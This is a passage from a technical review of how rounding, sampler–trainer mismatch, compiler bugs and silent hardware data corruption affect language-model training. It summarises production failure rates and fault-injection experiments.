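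A constant gradient bias b on a parabola with curvature h moves the stopping point by only b/h. The rounding bias here, however, depends on the weights, and ties became more frequent before the loss exploded at around step 7,000. Qiu and Yao describe a vicious cycle, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the growing weights caused the extra ties. Gradient clipping was on throughout and did not prevent the failure.

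Their fix changes the number subtracted from the scores, whose effect cancels in the division in exact arithmetic. When a row has tied largest scores, the modified program subtracts a multiple of the largest score if that score is positive, and zero if it is negative. Every factor is then below 1, so the sums of the products no longer cluster near midpoints. The fix changes the rounding but not the nominal loss f.

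With this change, GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion under each of two optimisers, and a larger version trained for 100,000 steps. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since the fix changes only the rounding, but the evidence covers one failure in one type of model. Qiu and Yao found similar ties and matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, a larger language model, but do not claim that its training would fail.

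The findings were the same on NVIDIA's A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs and on Huawei's Ascend 910B. A team that blamed a defective chip could have replaced all its hardware, even switching manufacturers, and still seen the loss explode.

### Two programs that disagree about the same weights

Reinforcement learning for language models usually involves two programs. A sampler generates text as fast as possible, and a trainer computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they use different kernels and add numbers in different orders. Because bfloat16 rounds each sum, (1 + 0.003) + 0.003 gives 1, while 1 + (0.003 + 0.003) gives 1.0078. Such differences build up through the layers, so the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token.

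Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens to which the sampler gave a probability of 1 and the trainer a probability of 0. Most differences are much smaller. In one example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", but the trainer gave the highest probability, 56%, to a colon and a line break. The largest differences tend to occur in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their parts, called experts. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that rounding explains the many small differences, while the rare large ones come mainly from the sampler and trainer sending tokens to different experts.

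The mismatch biases the gradient because the policy-gradient formula assumes that the actions come from the same probabilities p that the trainer differentiates. If they come from the sampler's probabilities q, the average update is

Σₐ q(a) R(a) ∇log p(a)

Suppose there are two actions, both with a reward of 1, and one weight controls the choice through a sigmoid. The trainer gives the second action a probability of 0.10, but the sampler chooses it 12% of the time. The average update should be 0.10 × 0.9 − 0.90 × 0.1 = 0, since neither action is better. Instead it is 0.12 × 0.9 − 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.02, so training makes the second action more likely. Training programs often subtract the average reward first, which removes the error in this example but not in general.

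To measure the effect on training, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduced VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. The paper compared runs of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that differed only in the sampler, and rounding differences on healthy machines were enough to ruin the run with an ordinary sampler. Its training reward reached 0.574 by step 280 and then fell to 0.255, while the reward with VeXact rose to 0.753. The final score on a set of competition mathematics problems was 0.067 with the ordinary sampler and 0.534 with VeXact.

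### Importance weights and higher precision

The standard correction multiplies each token's gradient by an importance weight, p/q. In the two-action example, the weights 0.10/0.12 and 0.90/0.88 bring the average update back to zero. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, the documentation for a model-training service, lists this correction as a built-in option.

Exact weights remove the bias for each token, given the text before it, but they can add a lot of noise. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the sampler gives it 0.001, the weight is 500, and that token dominates the update. On one trained model, Yu and colleagues calculated that exact weights raised a bound on the gradient's mean squared error to more than 20 times its value without a correction. To reduce the noise, Yao and colleagues capped the weights, which brings back some bias. Yu and colleagues made the cap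 tighter for tokens to which the trainer gives a high probability. On all three models they tested, this gave the best average score across five mathematics benchmarks of the methods they compared.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, compared corrections with a change of number format. FP16 and bfloat16 both have 16 bits, but FP16 uses ten of them for the fraction, so the gaps between adjacent values are an eighth as wide as bfloat16's. They trained a model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100%.

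| Method | Format | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| no correction for the mismatch | bfloat16 | 73% | collapsed |
| capped weight for each token | bfloat16 | 82% | collapsed |
| one weight per response, responses above the cap discarded | bfloat16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| higher precision in both programs | FP16 | 99% | stable |

In a second software framework, the first two methods peaked at 84% and 88% before collapsing. FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. Running only the sampler in FP32 also kept training stable, but made sampling nearly three times slower. But FP16 has a narrow range, with a largest value of about 65,000, so training needs loss scaling and values in very large models might overflow.

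Importance weights adjust the gradient to suit the trainer's probabilities, but users receive text from the sampler. Model parameters that are best under the trainer's arithmetic may not be best under the sampler's. Higher precision also reduces this problem, which importance weights leave unsolved.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* also found that, in the first ten steps of one run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the direction their rewards called for, whereas none did with VeXact. The paper attributes this to the optimiser exploiting numerical artefacts in the trainer. The measurement shows that the updates did not carry over reliably, but not that the optimiser exploited artefacts.

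Researchers still disagree about the remedy and about how the mismatch develops. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that a simple learning-rate schedule fixes the problem. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, capping token weights and also rejecting responses with a large total mismatch gave results close to those with VeXact, but the thresholds are hard to choose without a reference like VeXact. Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch grow before runs collapsed, while *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the numerical part as roughly constant during training.

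### When the compiler changes the program

A compiler bug can produce far larger errors than rounding does. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 confirmed bugs in PyTorch's compiler that gave wrong results without an error message. Such bugs accounted for 19.2% of the issues that PyTorch's developers marked high priority in the year to April 2025.

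One short program doubles a table x, makes a new table by joining x to a second table, swaps the new table's first two columns, and adds x to them. If x starts with the rows (0, 1) and (2, 3), the output should be (2, 2) and (10, 10). The compiled program returned (4, 0) and (12, 8), which is the result of swapping the columns of x as well.

The most serious case Li and colleagues describe is OLMo, a language model that they say failed to converge in training because of a compiler bug. The title of the bug report they cite refers only to a change in evaluation results during training when the team used the compiler in PyTorch 2.7.0.

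Backpropagation omits the slope of a hardware fault but can include that of a compiler bug. If the compiler mistranslates the program before the software derives the backward pass, backpropagation differentiates the mistranslated program. Apart from rounding, g is then the gradient of F, and Byrnes's argument does not apply. If the bug made the loss too low for certain weights, the gradient could lead training towards them. A bug that affects only the machine code for either the forward or the backward pass would behave more like the same permanent hardware fault on every chip.

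Running compiled and uncompiled versions of a test program on one machine can expose these bugs, but only if the program triggers them. Li and colleagues tried five existing tools that generate test programs, and together the tools detected only 33.8% of the bugs in their benchmark.

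## What defective machines did to real training runs

Hardware defects affect only a few chips, unlike rounding errors and compiler bugs. But a large run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, so it is likely to include some defective ones. Meta and ByteDance have published enough figures to estimate how often these chips disturb training. To find out what the errors do to a model, Ma and colleagues trained language models on machines they knew were defective.

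### How often it happens

Ma and colleagues report that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to SDC during 54 days of training its language model Llama 3. That is one every nine days, close to Google's estimate of one event every week or two for Gemini. Google's estimate doesn't include the number of chips, so it can't be converted to a rate per chip. For Llama 3, *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives a figure of 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days, that is about 21 million GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour), or one detected SDC event per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

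*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures from Meta for a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. It classifies 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, as numerical problems or SDC. Interruptions of all kinds occurred 2.3 times a day per 1,000 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, that is one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours, and one from numerical problems or SDC per 1.5 million. ByteDance's rate is similar. A detector running inside its training jobs confirmed 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, according to *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

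| Training | GPU-hours | Detected events | GPU-hours per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 21 million | 6 | 3.5 million |
| Meta, job on 32,000 GPUs | about 57 million | 37 | 1.5 million |
| ByteDance | 35 million | 18 | 1.9 million |

At these rates, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have between five and eleven detected events a week.

SDC's share of Meta's interruptions rose from 1.4% for Llama 3 (cited by Tung and colleagues) to 5.5%, and the rate per GPU-hour more than doubled. This doesn't show that chips are getting worse, because the newer category also includes NaN errors, which can have other causes, and six events are too few to give a precise rate for Llama 3. The 37 interruptions also came from only seven servers, about five from each. If the job used the same 4,000 servers throughout, about one in 570 was defective. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* gives a figure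 of about one in 1,000 for Meta's machines in general.

The most recent disclosure is Meta's account of its Prometheus cluster in Ohio, relayed in a Russian trade-press report, ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов*. Over a year, interruptions of all kinds there fell from about 1,000 to about 11 a day per 8,000 chips. The disclosure has no separate figure for SDC.

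All these counts are lower bounds, because they include only errors that someone noticed. Of ByteDance's 18 incidents, only three caused a visible training failure such as a NaN. If the same proportion held elsewhere, a company that looked only for visible failures would miss five out of six incidents. Even a known defect can be hard to trigger. When Lei and colleagues ran the small training program nanoGPT 50 times with identical settings on one faulty GPU, only one run diverged from the others. The detector also missed at least one faulty GPU, because the error occurred in a part of the network it didn't cover.

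An error can also affect only a tiny part of the model. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Salpekar and colleagues say that tracing such problems to a server took several hours to several days.

### Fifteen defective nodes and their healthy partners

Production figures can't show what an error did to the model, because nobody knows how the same run would have gone without it. Ma and colleagues compared training with and without such errors, using 15 nodes (servers with several machine-learning chips each) that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of SDC and that the provider lent them. Some of these nodes were healthy at first and began to fail only after being used for training.

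Ma and colleagues paired each defective node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, with the same data in the same order. Their compiler fixed the order of every operation, so rounding was identical too. They confirmed that all the healthy nodes produced identical results, so any difference on a defective node had to come from silent data corruption (SDC).

Simply comparing a defective node with a healthy one would still have been misleading, because one wrong value early in a step changes almost every later value, even if the hardware makes no further errors. Ma and colleagues therefore copied correct values from the healthy node to the defective one, at three levels of detail.

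| What they compared | What they copied from the healthy node | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| output of each block of the network | every block's output, in both passes | 4,500 steps |
| gradient at each step | the weights, after every step | 2,500 steps |
| loss and weights over time | nothing | 2,500 steps |

The blocks were attention blocks and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The second and third experiments used a model the size of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, and the first used one with half as many layers. The healthy node made all the comparisons, so the defective node could not corrupt them.

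### Large errors in single values, small errors in the gradient

Error rates within single blocks varied enormously between nodes. Node 11 was the worst, with 2.9% of the values in the attention blocks' forward pass wrong on average. Node 15 made errors only in the backward pass of the feed-forward blocks, in fewer than one value in 100 trillion. Nodes 2, 3 and 12 made no errors in this experiment. The errors also came in bursts. Node 7 computed correctly most of the time. Nodes 10 and 11 had their highest error rates in the first few steps, which Ma and colleagues attribute to heavier system load as training starts.

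On node 10, the average error among the wrong values in one block reached 1,120 times the correct value, and on node 9 it reached almost 10 trillion times. A relative error can be this large just because the correct value is close to zero, so these figures are a poor guide to the effect on training.

The gradient is a better guide. Ma and colleagues measured the ratio of the length of the error in g to the length of the correct gradient, and recorded each node's worst step. The largest ratio was 5.1%, on node 11, and most nodes stayed below 2%. An error of 5.1% can turn the gradient by at most three degrees. In Ajalloeian and Stich's condition for biased gradients, it corresponds to an r of about 0.003, far below the limit of 1. If the error always shrank in proportion to the full gradient, it would hardly slow training. But the measured gradients came from batches of 256 examples, and a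 batch gradient doesn't fall to zero at the minimum, so some bias could remain there.

An error that is small relative to the length of the whole gradient can also be large for a few weights. If 8 billion weights all had gradients of the same size, an error in one weight's gradient equal to 5.1% of the whole gradient's length would be about 4,600 times that weight's correct gradient. Adam would make that weight's updates too small for some time afterwards.

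### The same loss curve with different weights

In the third experiment, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate. The training loss on every defective node was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy node and had no spikes. This was true even of Node 10, which had consistently corrupted values and gradients in the earlier experiments.

Ma and colleagues found, however, that parameter drift, the distance between a defective node's weights and the healthy node's, kept growing. Node 13's weights matched the healthy node's exactly until step 450, then began to drift away quickly.

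Most nodes drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors millions of times more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the fault only triggers the drift, and that a sharply curved loss surface drives it. In the earlier example with minima at −1 and 1, the gap between two runs grows by about 10% per step near w = 0, so a first error a million times smaller would delay the same separation by only about 145 steps.

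The similar rates are good evidence that the size of the fault doesn't set the speed of the drift, but they don't show that the loss surface does. Adam could also explain the similar rates, because the learning rate largely determines how far it moves each weight. Once two runs start to move in different directions, they may separate at a similar speed on any node. A control run on a healthy node, with the last digit of one weight changed, could help to settle this. If it produced the same drift, the fault would only be a trigger. In pre-training, Ma and colleagues compared only defective nodes with healthy ones.

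They also describe the models as converging to different minima, but their measurements don't support this. The runs stopped after 2,500 steps of a 100,000-step learning-rate schedule, and the first 2,000 were warm-up, in which the learning rate gradually rises to its full value. The models were still far from any minimum, so the drift shows only that they were taking different paths.

### Fine-tuning and one ruined model

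Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing language model, Mistral-7B, which means they continued its training on a narrower task. They did this with six sets of questions on each of 15 defective nodes, for a total of 90 runs. In 28 runs, the resulting model gave exactly the same answers as the model trained on the healthy node. In 60, some answers differed, but accuracy stayed between 2.8 points below and 4.1 points above the healthy result. In the other two, both on node 6, accuracy was zero.

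One of these failures was on CosmosQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The model answered 56.33% correctly before fine-tuning and 90.79% after fine-tuning on the healthy node. On node 6, the loss spiked near the end of the run, and the resulting model answered no questions correctly. Random guesses would have got some of the multiple-choice questions right, so the model had probably stopped producing valid answers. The loss also spiked on nodes 4 and 7, but in the middle of the run. Training recovered, and both models reached 90.32%. The model trained on node 6 also scored zero on RACE, a set of questions from English examinations, where the healthy node's model scored 87.47%.

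Nothing in the earlier measurements singled out node 6.

| Node | Wrong values in attention, forward pass | Worst gradient error | CosmosQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.2% | 90.79% |
| 6 | about 2 in a billion | 0.4% | 0% |
| 9 | about 1 in 90,000 | 1.7% | 89.97% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 89.97% |
| 11 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 90.61% |

Node 11 made errors over ten million times as often as node 6 in the forward pass of attention, yet all six of its fine-tuned models worked. Timing seems to have mattered more than error frequency on CosmosQA, where the late spike left no time to recover. But the error measurements came from other runs with a different model, so node 6 may have made much larger errors during fine-tuning.

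### Is another minimum with the same loss any worse?

Healthy training runs reach different weights with the same loss when the data come in a different order, so a developer might see no harm in a fault that does only this. To see how much difference is normal, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the model again on the healthy node with another random seed, which changed the order of the data, and counted how many answers differed from the original healthy model's.

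| Task | Different answers after changing the seed | Different answers on defective nodes |
|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 6.7% | 3.3% to 6.2% |
| RACE | 10.0% | 6.4% to 7.0% |
| MathQA | 56.8% | 32.3% to 42.2% |
| OpenbookQA | 18.7% | 14.1% to 17.4% |
| BoolQ | 5.3% | 2.7% to 4.1% |
| ScienceQA | 14.6% | 2.5% to 21.5% |

The last column leaves out node 6's two failures and the runs with no differences. On five of the six tasks, the other defective nodes all changed fewer answers than the new seed did. On ScienceQA, six nodes changed more answers than the seed, and node 9 changed 21.5%. But node 9's model was slightly more accurate than the healthy one, and a single alternative seed is a rough measure of normal variation. These results mostly support the view that drift alone does no harm.

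The pre-training results support it less strongly. Each node evaluated its own loss, so the matching curves show the computed loss F, which can match between nodes even if the nominal loss f doesn't. The difference between F and f is probably negligible on nodes that rarely make errors, but it might not be on node 11. A model's average loss can also stay the same while its answers to particular questions change.

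The two failures on node 6 are the main evidence against the view. They show that a defect that has so far caused only harmless drift can still ruin a model later, though they don't show that drift itself is harmful, since drifting weights can work as well as any others. A developer therefore can't conclude from an ordinary loss curve that the hardware is sound, and has no identical healthy run to compare it with.

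### How far the results carry over

Each model in the study trained entirely on one node. In a large run, averaging across machines would dilute most of a defective node's errors, so the experiments exaggerate the effect of ordinary errors. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their setting makes the effects more visible.

Ma and colleagues saw no loss spikes in their short pre-training runs, but they point out that such spikes do occur in practice and that a longer run or a larger model might have produced them.

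The measurements also reduced the number of errors. Copying values between nodes left the chips idle more often, and some defects appear only under heavy load. Node 14 made errors only rarely in over 4,000 steps when Ma and colleagues corrected every block, but its gradient was wrong at every step when they corrected only the weights after each step. Nodes 2, 3 and 12, which had made no errors in the first experiment, also produced wrong gradients in the second, although the larger model may have contributed. The error rates for single blocks are therefore probably too low. The checksums they tried as a detection method had the same drawback.

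The results are also limited to defects that the provider's tests can detect, because all 15 nodes had failed those tests.

### Why the same defect does more damage in some runs

If the loss surface determines how much damage a fault does, the same machines should do more harm when training is less stable. Follow-up experiments on 12 defective nodes tested this by changing the training settings while keeping the hardware the same. The standard model had 24 layers and a hidden size of 2,304 (the number of values that represent each token), and trained for 5,000 steps on web text.

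The learning rate and the decay rate of q (Adam's running average of squared gradients) controlled stability. Raising either makes loss spikes more likely even on healthy hardware. In the table, a node counts as "clearly worse" if its final loss was more than 0.5% above the healthy node's.

| Learning rate | Decay rate of q | Final loss, healthy node | Worst defective node | Nodes clearly worse |
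|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.6745 | +0.17% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 2.6350 | +0.32% | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.6133 | diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 2.7042 | +0.27% | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 2.7578 | +3.08% | 6 |

With stable settings, the defects made almost no difference, and some defective nodes finished with a lower loss than the healthy one. With the highest learning rate, training diverged on one defective node after a loss spike at around step 2,000. That learning rate gave the lowest loss on the healthy node, so a team that chooses its learning rate on healthy hardware may pick the one that makes training most vulnerable to a defective chip.

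This is stronger evidence for the role of the loss surface than the similar drift rates are, because the defects stayed the same while the damage changed. However, each setting had only one healthy run for comparison. When training is unstable, a healthy run with a different seed might also have had spikes and a higher final loss, so some of the apparent damage may be no more than a change of seed would cause.

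The effect of the faults also depended on the stage of training. In another test with the learning rate of 0.005, the defective nodes started from a checkpoint that a healthy node had saved at step 2,000, after warm-up. They trained to step 6,000, and the worst finished only 0.05% above the healthy loss. The faults had apparently done most of their harm early in training, when the loss surface is usually sharper.

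Starting the defective nodes later didn't always help. Another set of runs used a learning rate of 0.002 and a decay rate of 0.99, and started from a healthy checkpoint at step 3,000. The healthy node then trained without significant spikes, but many defective nodes had severe ones. Five finished clearly worse, the worst by 1.21%. One possible reason is that the higher decay rate had led training into a sharper region before the defective nodes took over.

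Model size affected whether some defects appeared. One node computed correctly with a hidden size of 1,024 but made errors with 2,048, perhaps because the smaller model didn't use the faulty circuit or didn't load the chip heavily enough. When errors did occur, they usually weren't more harmful in larger models. With stable settings and hidden sizes of 4,096 and 6,144, almost every node finished within 0.13% of the healthy loss.

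The exception was a node that had shown no errors with the standard model. When it trained a model with a hidden size of 6,144, it produced very large gradient spikes, the loss slowly rose, and then NaNs appeared. Another run on the same node skipped every step that contained a NaN, but it still diverged after about 1,500 steps because skipping those steps did not stop the gradients from exploding.

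## Which faults fade and which leave lasting damage

The same defective node could be harmless in one run and ruin another, and researchers could not control where or when its errors occurred. In fault injection, they instead train on healthy hardware, corrupt chosen numbers at chosen steps, and compare the result with an uncorrupted run. They can then move the same fault to another layer, or from the forward to the backward pass, to see how its effect changes.

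In exchange, researchers have to decide what a fault looks like. If they choose badly, the results may not apply to real chips.

### How to imitate a defective chip

Simulating the chip's circuits throughout training would be the most faithful method, but it is far too slow. The doctoral thesis *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023) estimates that a million such experiments on a small image-recognition network would take 46,000 years with eight processor threads.

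The simplest shortcut is to change numbers in the training program itself. *TrainSDC* flips four random bits in every number it corrupts. In a 16-bit number, this flips the first exponent bit a quarter of the time, so many corrupted values become extremely large. Exponent bits flipped least often in the circuit simulations by Tung and colleagues, so *TrainSDC* injects harsher faults than most defects would cause.

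*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* injects faults closer to the hardware, at individual GPU instructions. A tool adds code that flips a bit in one input just before a matrix-multiply instruction and restores the input just after. Only the product is wrong, and the error spreads from there as it would from a faulty multiplier.

Tyagi and colleagues simulated stuck-at faults one at a time in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. One fault in a matrix unit corrupted 3 × 3 patches of the result, always in the same bit position, while one in a cache corrupted a whole row. The chip's own error checks missed some of these patterns, and the team replayed those during real training runs.

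In all these language-model experiments, faults occur on a schedule or at random. In a defective chip, when a fault occurs depends partly on the numbers being processed. The experiments therefore can't show whether training moves towards or away from weights that trigger a fault, only what happens after a fault occurs.

### Peak and final deviation

To separate brief disturbances from lasting ones, *TrainSDC* subtracts the clean run's loss from the faulty run's loss at each step and records two numbers:

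peak deviation = the largest difference at any step from the first fault onwards

final deviation = the difference at the last step

A fault has faded if its peak is high but its final deviation is near zero. Clean runs also differ slightly from one another, so the paper compares the peak and the final deviation with the largest differences among clean runs. For the language model SmolLM2-135M, these were about 0.009 at any one step and 0.0005 at the end.

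The experiments used this model and NanoChat-GPT-124M, each with well under 200 million weights. Each run corrupted 100,000 numbers in the output of one operation in one layer, at 1% of its steps. The runs lasted about 800 and 950 steps, so only eight to ten steps were faulty. The last fault could come shortly before the end of a run, so a deviation measured at the end may not be permanent.

The operations differed sharply in the forward pass. In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much each token draws on the values of the others.

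| Corrupted output | Peak deviation | Final deviation |
|---|---|---|
| queries and keys | small | largest |
| values and feed-forward blocks | large | mostly fades |
| normalisation (rescaling between blocks) | large | also high |

On SmolLM2, the pattern remained when the faults moved to another layer, when they hit 1% of each output instead of a fixed number of values, and when they occurred a tenth as often (in about one step per run). Location mattered much less in the backward pass, where faults in most places caused similarly large deviations.

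### What the softmax hides

Attention multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score. The softmax then exponentiates a token's scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving shares that add up to 1.

Suppose a token has scores of 1 and 0 for two tokens whose values are 2 and −1. The shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.73 × 2 − 0.27 × 1 = 1.19. If a fault in a query or key raises the first score from 1 to 1,000, the shares become 1 and 0 and the output becomes 2. The output can't exceed 2, the larger value, however large the score is. If a fault instead changes the value 2 to 2 million, the output is about 1.5 million.

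The block then adds this output to its input, which makes a limited error even harder to notice. A query or key fault therefore makes a token draw on the wrong information without producing any unusual number.

This explains the low peak better than the lasting damage. *TrainSDC* attributes the damage to the effect of the incorrect shares on the weight updates. But corrupted values affect the updates too, and the experiments don't establish why one effect lasts longer than the other.

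Query and key faults also caused little of the damage in another test by the same team, which used two larger models built like Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B but trained from random weights. The test corrupted ten numbers at nearly every step, and the final deviations were 0.017 and 0.023. Protecting only the queries and keys reduced them by 2% and 7%, whereas protecting only the backward pass reduced them by 98% and 95%. With so few numbers corrupted, nearly all the lasting damage came through the gradients. With 100,000 corrupted numbers, unprotected training diverged, and protecting the backward pass alone was not enough.

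### Why small gradients are more vulnerable

The effect of an exponent flip depends on whether the bit was 0 or 1. Number the eight exponent bits of bfloat16 from j = 0 for the last to j = 7 for the first. If the result is still an ordinary number, then

flipping bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ

flipping bit j from 1 to 0 divides it by the same factor

Flipping exponent bit 4 multiplies a gradient by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, if the bit is 0, and divides it by the same factor if the bit is 1. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, has the exponent field 01101011, where bit 4 is 0, so the flip raises it to 0.0625. A gradient of 2⁻⁵, about 0.03, has the field 01111010, where bit 4 is 1, so the flip reduces it to about half a millionth.

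A gradient entry that becomes too small drops out of the update, but one that becomes 65,536 times too large can dominate it. For numbers from 2⁻¹⁵ (about 0.00003) up to 2, bits 4, 5 and 6 are all 1, so of the four high bits, only an error in the first can enlarge the number. Below 2⁻¹⁵, where many gradients fall, at least one of the other three bits is 0, and changing it to 1 also enlarges the number.

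*TrainSDC* tested the rule with nine settings of loss scaling, which shifts every gradient's exponent, and compared the predicted risk with the measured final deviation. The rankings agreed well on the Qwen model, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation on the Llama model was 0.65, which could be due to chance.

### Faults inside matrix multiplications

The experiments in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* fit the rule. A Llama-type model with 60 million weights trained for 1,000 steps, with one chosen bit flipped in about one step out of ten, always at the same place on the chip.

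| Bit flipped | Factor | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| sign or fraction | none, or less than 2 | not measurable |
| exponent, j = 0 to 2 | 2 to 16 | not measurable |
| exponent, j = 3 and 4 | 256 and 65,536 | higher final loss |
| exponent, j = 5 to 7 | 2³² or more | NaN |

A matrix multiplication adds up many products, which probably explains why a wrong sign in one of them did no measurable harm.

Next, the team injected faults into one kernel at a time. The model used five matrix-multiplication kernels in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass. Flipping the first exponent bit produced NaNs in almost all of them, but the final loss rose almost exclusively when the fault was in a backward kernel. Only backward faults made the gradient much longer than usual, raising its length from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity.

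Forward-pass faults in what appears to be the kernel for attention scores pushed the largest score as high as 3 × 10²⁰, but the final loss hardly changed, as the softmax example would suggest. The weights drifted away from those of the healthy run in every case, whether or not the loss rose.

To test how often a fault must occur to do damage, the team repeated one of the most harmful faults at different rates, using ten random seeds.

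| Share of steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| none | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| every step | 7.38 |

The flipped bit, j = 6, is 1 in any number between about 10⁻¹⁹ and 2, so flipping it reduces the number almost to zero. The damage therefore probably came from numbers of 2 or more, which the flip multiplies by 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Small numbers are more vulnerable to flips in most other exponent bits.

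The damage also depended on how long the fault lasted: a fault that began at step 500 left no measurable trace by step 1,000 if it lasted one step, but left the loss at 4.35 if it lasted nine. With gradient clipping off, a single corrupted gradient entered Adam's running average and froze the weights it reached, as in the earlier example of an overflowing q. Training continued when clipping was on, although the loss rose repeatedly. When clipping reduced a gradient of infinite length to zero, Adam still moved the weights, using only its stored average of earlier gradients.

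The longest runs lasted 10,000 steps, with a fault about every 100 steps that stayed active for one to five steps. The team chose the two most harmful kernels, along with bits that were likely to do damage without causing NaNs. The final loss rose by 0.11 for the model with 60 million weights, 0.12 for the one with 350 million and 0.08 for the one with 1.3 billion. The faulty runs ended with the loss that healthy runs had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average, compared with less than two for a reversed gradient on the one-weight parabola.

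### Defects that stay in the machine

Tyagi and colleagues simulated a single defective GPU among 16. Once the fault began, it lasted until the end of training and caused an error at each step with a fixed probability. They completed 7,664 runs with two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million weights. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, and counted a run as unchanged if it ended within 1% of the fault-free value of 28.54.

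Between 57% and 76% of the runs were unchanged. For the smaller model, the outcome depended on the number format (FP8, for example, uses only eight bits).

| Format | Unchanged | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format and FP16 as the least, based on how widely the final perplexity varied. But training crashed most often with FP8 and least often with FP16. They attribute the crashes to the narrow range of the lower-precision formats, but this can't explain the crashes with bfloat16, which has a far wider range than FP16. Training may have crashed more often with bfloat16 than with FP16 because flipping the first exponent bit can multiply a bfloat16 number by 2¹²⁸, compared with 2¹⁶ in FP16.

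Perplexity was indistinguishable from normal when errors occurred in up to 1% of steps, but it was worse at 5% and above. Even when FP16 runs had an error at every step, their median perplexity was 28.58. But the worst 5% of these runs ended at 192 or more, so it is hard to judge the risk from a particular defect by the typical result.

Some damaged runs had occasional NaNs and recovered after the program skipped those updates. In runs with frequent NaNs, the program skipped so many updates that training stalled and the loss rose. Other runs had no NaNs but settled at a higher loss. In a fourth group, the loss looked normal while the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy run's. Some models from this group, and some that had recovered from spikes, scored lower than fault-free models on two language tests. These lower scores are weaker evidence of damage than a higher loss, because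 healthy models with equal perplexity can also differ on such tests.

Faults that began at step 2,571 did more harm than faults that began at step 5,142 or 7,713. Tyagi and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of early training. But a fault that starts earlier also has more steps to cause errors in, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

Which quantity an error affected mattered more than the format. Errors in a layer's weight gradients had little effect, while errors in its forward output or in the backward signal it passed on led to crash rates of around 60% at matched fault rates. A likely reason is that errors in the output or backward signal spread to other layers before the machines average their weight gradients, which an error in one layer's weight gradients can't do. Tyagi and colleagues point out that this averaging dilutes an error in the weight gradients,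 but that is a less likely explanation because, in ordinary data-parallel training, the other errors also reach the rest of the machines through averaged weight gradients.

### Errors that outlive their step

To study how an error that lasts one step can do harm for thousands, He and colleagues ran more than 2.9 million fault injections, mostly on image-recognition networks. Each injection flipped one bit in one storage element of a simulated chip for one clock cycle. In 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the network, final accuracy was about normal. Some of the remaining runs produced NaNs, and in others accuracy stayed low for thousands of steps without an obvious numerical error.

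In every such run, within two steps of the fault, the error had entered a running average that the program carries from step to step, such as Adam's record of past gradients or the running variance in batch normalisation. Batch normalisation is a method of rescaling the numbers between layers that was standard in image recognition.

Batch normalisation updates its running variance during training but uses it only when the network is tested, so a corrupted variance can leave training accuracy normal while test accuracy collapses. If a fault sets the variance to 10³⁰, it takes about 660 steps to fall back to 1 when each step keeps 90% of the old value, and about 6,900 when each step keeps 99%. He et al. saw this kind of failure only in a network that kept 99%, whose normal run lasted 1,960 steps.

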